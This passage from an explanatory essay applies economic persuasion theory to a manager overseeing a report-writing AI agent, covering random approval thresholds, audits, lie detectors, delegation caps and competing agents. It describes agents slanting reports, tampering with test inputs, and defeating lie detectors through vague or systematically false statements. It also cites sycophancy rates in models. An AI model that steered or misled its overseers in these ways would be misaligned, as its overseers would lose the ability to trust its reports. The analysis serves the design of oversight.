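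She can avoid the temptation by delegating the decision to someone who does not feel it. A reviewer who loses three times as much from approving a bad project as from rejecting a good one will approve only projects with at least a 75% chance of being good. Whoever applies the standard must also be able to tell whether 70% or 75% of recommended projects are good, which takes about 300 outcomes.

A strict standard backfires if the agent can't supply evidence strong enough to meet it. Suppose the agent's best test passes every good project and a fifth of the bad ones, so a project that passes is 68% likely to be good. With a standard of 0.75, the principal approves nothing and is right 70 times in 100. With a standard of 0.68, she would be right 86 times. She may not know how strong the agent's evidence can be, and an agent that slants its reports has an incentive to understate it. If the agent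 reports candidly, she would be right 86 times even with a standard of 0.5, so she makes 16 fewer correct decisions in 100 with the strict standard.

### An unpredictable standard

An agent that thinks the manager's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 expects 30% approval however it reports. The manager can create that uncertainty by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 before reading each report and approving if her posterior is at least that high. Her chance of approving then equals her posterior, which averages 0.3.

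Kolotilin, Li and colleagues prove a general version in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (2015). The receiver acts when her estimate of the state reaches a threshold that only she knows, and the sender can inform her in any way. If we plot her chance of acting against her threshold, the area under the curve always equals the expected state before any report. When every threshold is equally likely, that area is the approval rate, so the sender's choice of how to inform her can't change it.

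The drawback is that she sometimes acts against her own judgement. If she is 70% sure that a project is good, she still rejects it 30% of the time. She makes up to 12.5 fewer correct decisions per 100 than if she chose what looked best given the same beliefs, with the largest loss when she is 25% or 75% sure.

She also loses her guarantee. An agent that gains nothing from shaping its reports also gains nothing from informing her. If it says nothing, she approves 30 of every 100 projects at random and is right 58 times in 100. If it reveals everything, she is right every time, because the draw makes no difference when she is certain. Small motives determine which it does. Against a fixed threshold, an agent that gave her interests 90% of the weight it gave to approval still slanted its reports as much as one that ignored her. Against the random threshold, a weight of 1% is enough to make full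 disclosure its best rule. If writing reports takes a little effort, that pushes it towards silence.

The principal can remove the ambiguity by making high thresholds more likely than low ones, since Kolotilin and colleagues show that full disclosure is then the sender's best rule. One way is to draw two numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and use the larger as her threshold. Her chance of approving is then the square of her posterior, so the agent gets 30% of projects approved by revealing everything and 9% by revealing nothing. If she used the smaller number, the agent would do best to reveal nothing, and she would approve 51% of projects and make the right decision only about half of the time.

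| Her rule for approving | Correct decisions in 100 if the agent can establish the truth | The same, if its best test passes a fifth of bad projects |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% likely to be good | 70 | 70 |
| At least 68% | 86 | 86 |
| At least 75% | 90 | 70 |
| One random number | 58 to 100 | 58 to 81 |
| The larger of two random numbers | 100 | 77 |

Drawing two numbers and using the larger as the standard looks best when the evidence can be conclusive, and it still leaves the principal better off than the 0.75 standard when the evidence can't be. But the rule works only if she abides by the draw, which will sometimes mean rejecting a project she is fairly sure is good.

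The manager must also keep the draw secret from the agent. If the agent learned each random number before writing its report, it could aim for exactly that posterior. With a single number per project, it would get 66% of projects approved, and she would be right 64 times in 100. Kolotilin and colleagues find that a sender gains nothing by asking the receiver for her threshold and tailoring the report to her answer, but this assumes that she answers in her own interest, so it does not protect a manager who simply tells the agent what would convince her.

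### Evidence of her own

The principal's guarantee is whatever she could achieve without the agent, so evidence that doesn't come from the agent raises it. Suppose she chooses a test that passes 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, and runs it herself. If she relies on the test alone, she is right 80 times in 100. The agent can still influence her decisions on the 62 projects that fail, of which 6 are good. It can get 12 of those approved, half of them good, so she approves 50 projects in total and is still right 80 times.

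This requires a test that the agent cannot tamper with. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) mentions a model by Eduardo Perez-Richet and Vasiliki Skreta in which the sender falsifies the test's inputs. An agent that writes the code and prepares the test data could do that.

The principal can also investigate some recommended projects at random and learn the truth about them. If she investigates 12 of the 60 that the agent recommends, she catches 6 bad ones on average and is right 76 times in 100. The agent has no reason to change its rule, because its recommendation is still just convincing enough for her to accept the other 48. Every two investigations therefore prevent one wrong decision on average.

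A principal who checks whenever she is in doubt can limit steering much more than one who checks a fixed quota at random. In the earlier example where a check cost 0.1, the option of checking was enough to make her right about 97 times in 100. The agent could avoid those checks by giving her better information, but it can't avoid random ones.

*Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) finds, however, that a sender who addresses the public makes its signals less informative as verification gets easier. The sender also moves from persuasion to falsification and, once verification is easy enough, to repression.

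### Detecting false statements

Min and Ederer study a detector that flags each false statement with some probability and never flags a true one. The sender must call every project either "good" or "bad", and the receiver knows how well the detector works.

Suppose the detector catches half of all false statements:

1. If the agent kept its usual rule, it would call 30 good projects and 30 bad ones "good". The detector would expose 15 of the bad ones. The remaining 45 would be 67% likely to be good, and the manager would be right 85 times in 100.
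2. Since 67% is more than the agent needs, it can call more bad projects "good". It does this for 60 of the 70, and the detector exposes 30 of them.
3. That leaves 30 good and 30 bad projects without a flag. She approves all 60 and is right 70 times in 100, exactly as if she had no detector.

The agent can offset better detection in this way until the detector catches 4/7 of false statements (about 57%), when the agent is calling every bad project "good". The next table applies Min and Ederer's formulas to the approval example.

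| False statements caught | Bad projects called "good" | Good projects called "bad" | Approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43% | 0% | 60% | 70 in 100 |
| 30% | 61% | 0% | 60% | 70 in 100 |
| 50% | 86% | 0% | 60% | 70 in 100 |
| 80% | 95% | 56% | 47% | 83 in 100 |
| 90% | 97% | 77% | 39% | 91 in 100 |

Above 57%, the agent starts to call good projects "bad", and the principal still approves them. If the detector flags the statement, she knows that the project is good. If the detector misses it, she approves anyway, because an unflagged "bad" is as likely to describe a good project as a bad one. From this point on, improvements in the detector do help her.

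Investigating a random half of the recommended projects would have left the principal right 85 times in 100, while a detector that catches half of all false statements leaves her right only 70 times. The detector helps less because a project it does not flag looks better than before, and the agent uses that extra credibility to recommend more bad projects. A project that nobody investigated remains as doubtful as before. A checker should therefore tell her which statements it has confirmed as well as which it has found false. Min and Ederer's analysis supports this, because a sender cannot offset a detector that reveals the truth whatever the sender says.

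Lie detection does not limit steering when the agent can be vague. If the agent may also say "this project is either good or bad", it can say that about the 60 projects it wants approved and "bad" about the other 40. Every statement is true, so the detector flags none of them and the manager still approves 60. Most of the steering in the approval example works through true statements such as "passed the acceptance tests", which a lie detector would not flag.

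Min and Ederer also prove that detection of any strength is useless when there are three or more states, even if the sender must name one of them. Suppose 30 projects are good, 30 are late and 40 are unsafe, and the manager wants only the good ones. The agent could call every good or late project "unsafe" and every unsafe project "good". Every statement is then false, so the manager learns nothing from a flag. She approves the 60 projects the agent calls "unsafe" because half of them are good. A real agent is unlikely to talk like this, but the example shows why counting false statements is a poor measure of how far an agent misleads.

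Better detection can even hurt her when the agent is bound to its rule only some of the time. Suppose it is bound half of the time, which is too little for her to trust any recommendation without a detector. With a weak detector, the agent does best to call good projects "bad" and hope the detector flags the lie. If the detector catches just under 1/7 of false statements, she approves about 4 good projects in every 100 projects because of flags, and she decides correctly about 74 times. If it catches more than that, unflagged recommendations become credible enough for the agent's usual rule to work, and she is back to 70 correct decisions.

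All of this assumes that the agent does not mind being caught. If it also lost future approvals each time it was flagged, honesty could become its best rule. With a detector that catches 20% of false statements, a bad project called "good" wins approval 80% of the time, so the penalty per flag would have to be worth more than four approvals. The principal would then be right every time. But such a penalty would give the agent a strong reason to switch to vague statements, so it works only if she rejects projects that the agent won't describe plainly.

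When the sender isn't bound to any rule and checking is costly, Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, find that some lying persists even in the equilibrium that is best for the receiver. In that equilibrium, senders with the best news make precise, true claims, senders with the worst news falsely make the same claims, and the receiver inspects those claims at random.

### Restricting the agent's choices

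A principal can also let the agent decide within limits instead of asking it for reports. Bengt Holmström analysed this kind of delegation in the 1970s and 1980s, and in 2002 Wouter Dessein compared it with asking for advice from an agent that is free to say anything.

Their results are easiest to see in the earlier cheap-talk example, where needs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent wants every budget to be 0.1 above the need.

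| What the manager does | Her expected loss |
|---|---|
| Sets the budget without advice | 0.083 |
| Sets it after the agent's best credible report ("small" or "large") | 0.031 |
| Lets the agent set any budget | 0.010 |
| Lets the agent set any budget up to 0.9 | 0.009 |

If the agent decides, every budget is 0.1 too high but reflects everything the agent knows, whereas the principal would have only the coarse report to work from. Dessein found more generally that delegating is better than asking for advice when the agent's bias is small compared with the uncertainty about the facts.

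Holmström asked which choices the principal should allow. The cap of 0.9 affects only projects that need more than 0.8. Their average need is 0.9, so the cap gives them the right budget on average. Caps matter more when the agent is more biased. With a bias of 0.3, the principal loses 0.09 under unrestricted delegation, more than if she decided without advice. A cap of 0.7 cuts the loss to 0.054. Once the bias reaches 0.5, no cap helps and she should set the budget herself.

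If the principal delegates a yes-or-no decision, the agent will approve everything and she will be right 30 times in 100. She could instead require it to approve exactly 30 projects in every 100. An agent that cares only about the number of approvals then has no reason to prefer one project to another. If it cares even slightly about her payoff, it picks the good ones and she is right nearly every time. If it picks at random, she is right 58 times in 100. If it prefers bad projects because they are less work, she is right 40 times. The quota also relies on her prior. If only 10 projects in 100 are actually good, a quota of 30 forces at least 20 bad approvals.

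Neither the cap nor the quota depends on the agent's reports, so the agent cannot steer the principal through how it words them or which tests it chooses. But she gives up any chance to correct an individual decision.

### Several agents

If one agent holds back information, another agent that knows the same facts might supply it. In 2017 work on persuasion by several senders, Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica identified conditions under which competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones would, according to Yachbes and Tardos.

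Competition between agents doesn't guarantee the manager better information when the agents want the same thing. Suppose two agents want approval and both use the 60% rule, recommending the same projects. Neither can get more projects approved by changing its reports, so this is an equilibrium, and the manager is right 70 times in 100. In another equilibrium, both agents reveal everything because neither can hide what the other discloses, but both prefer the first equilibrium.

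If instead one agent wants approval, the other wants rejection, and each can add information to what the other reports, only full disclosure leaves neither with anything to gain. When the principal's posterior for a group of projects is above zero but below 0.5, the first agent gains by revealing enough to bring some of them up to 0.5. When it is at least 0.5 but below 1, the second gains by revealing enough to bring some of them just below 0.5. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and co-authors proposed AI safety via debate, which also relies on opposed interests, with two AI systems arguing in front of a human judge.

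*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents need not be direct opponents. It assumes that the user's payoff is close to some weighted average of the agents' payoffs, up to a constant (that is, it lies near their convex hull). In the paper's example, a doctor consults several AI systems, each of which aims for good treatment but also favours one drug company's products. The company preferences cancel out in the average, leaving the doctor's own goal.

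The approval example shows how the proof works. Agent A gets the manager's payoff plus 2 for each approval, and agent B gets the manager's payoff plus 2 for each rejection. The average of their payoffs is the manager's payoff plus 1. If the manager had only one of these agents, A would use the 60% rule and B would say nothing, and she would be right 70 times in 100 either way.

1. Either agent could reveal everything. She would then decide correctly every time, whichever of them did it. Per project, A would get 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 on average and B would get 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4.
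2. In equilibrium, neither agent can do better by switching to full disclosure, so A must already be getting at least 1.6 and B at least 2.4, or 4 together.
3. Every project is either approved or rejected, so their combined payoff is always twice her payoff plus 2.
4. Twice her payoff plus 2 is therefore at least 4, and her payoff is at least 1, which is the maximum.

In general, if the weighted average is within *ε* of her payoff for every action and state, she gets within 2*ε* of what a perfectly aligned agent would give her, even if she doesn't know the weights. With *ε* at 0.05, she is right at least 90 times in 100. Above 0.15, this guarantee falls below the 70 times in 100 she can be right by ignoring the agents.

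This version of the result requires that a single aligned agent could teach her the best action. Collina and colleagues drop that requirement for a user who evaluates every agent and then works only with the one that serves her best. The same steps apply because she would choose an agent that switched to the aligned rule. Choosing a supplier after a trial period is a similar arrangement. The agents must still care about what she does when she has chosen a rival. They must also respond to each other's rules, because meeting the condition is not enough if each acts as though it were alone.

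Agents from different suppliers may be too similar. If every agent gets her payoff plus 2 for each approval, every average of their payoffs has the same bias towards approval, and adding more such agents doesn't help. The closest average is then off by 1, and the theorem guarantees her nothing. One agent with an equal bias towards rejection would restore the full guarantee, even if a hundred others were biased towards approval.

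Collina and colleagues suggest that the condition may arise naturally, because developers who all aim at the user's goal and miss in different directions will be right on average. Their proof assumes that the errors are independent and average to zero. Even under these assumptions, their formula gives about 1,000 agents as the number needed in the approval example to bring *ε* down to 0.05 with 95% confidence, and 113 to reach 0.15, which only matches the floor the principal already has. These are worst-case figures, but the independence assumption is a bigger weakness. Developers who train on people's approval are likely to push their systems in the same direction, and the sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% that Chandra and colleagues cite for leading models suggest a shared bias.

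The experiments test whether weighted averages come closer to a person's preferences than any single model does. In one, a language model was told to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios like an everyday person, and rewording its instructions 100 ways produced 100 slightly different judges. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single judge. For average human ratings of films, the reduction was about 75%. Combinations of up to nine language models also matched real people's answers to opinion surveys better than the best single model did.

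But for films the simple average did worse than the best single model, which independent errors around the right answer would not produce. The improvement came from weights fitted to the person's known preferences. Except in the survey data, the judges were also versions of one model. The tests measured average error, while the theorem needs the error to be small for every action and state.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small games with up to six agents and mostly invented payoffs, letting the simulated agents adjust their rules until none could gain by changing. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and in most cases adding a second agent helped significantly. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that such equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler settings, and that their model also assumes a user who updates correctly and agents that stay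 bound to their rules.
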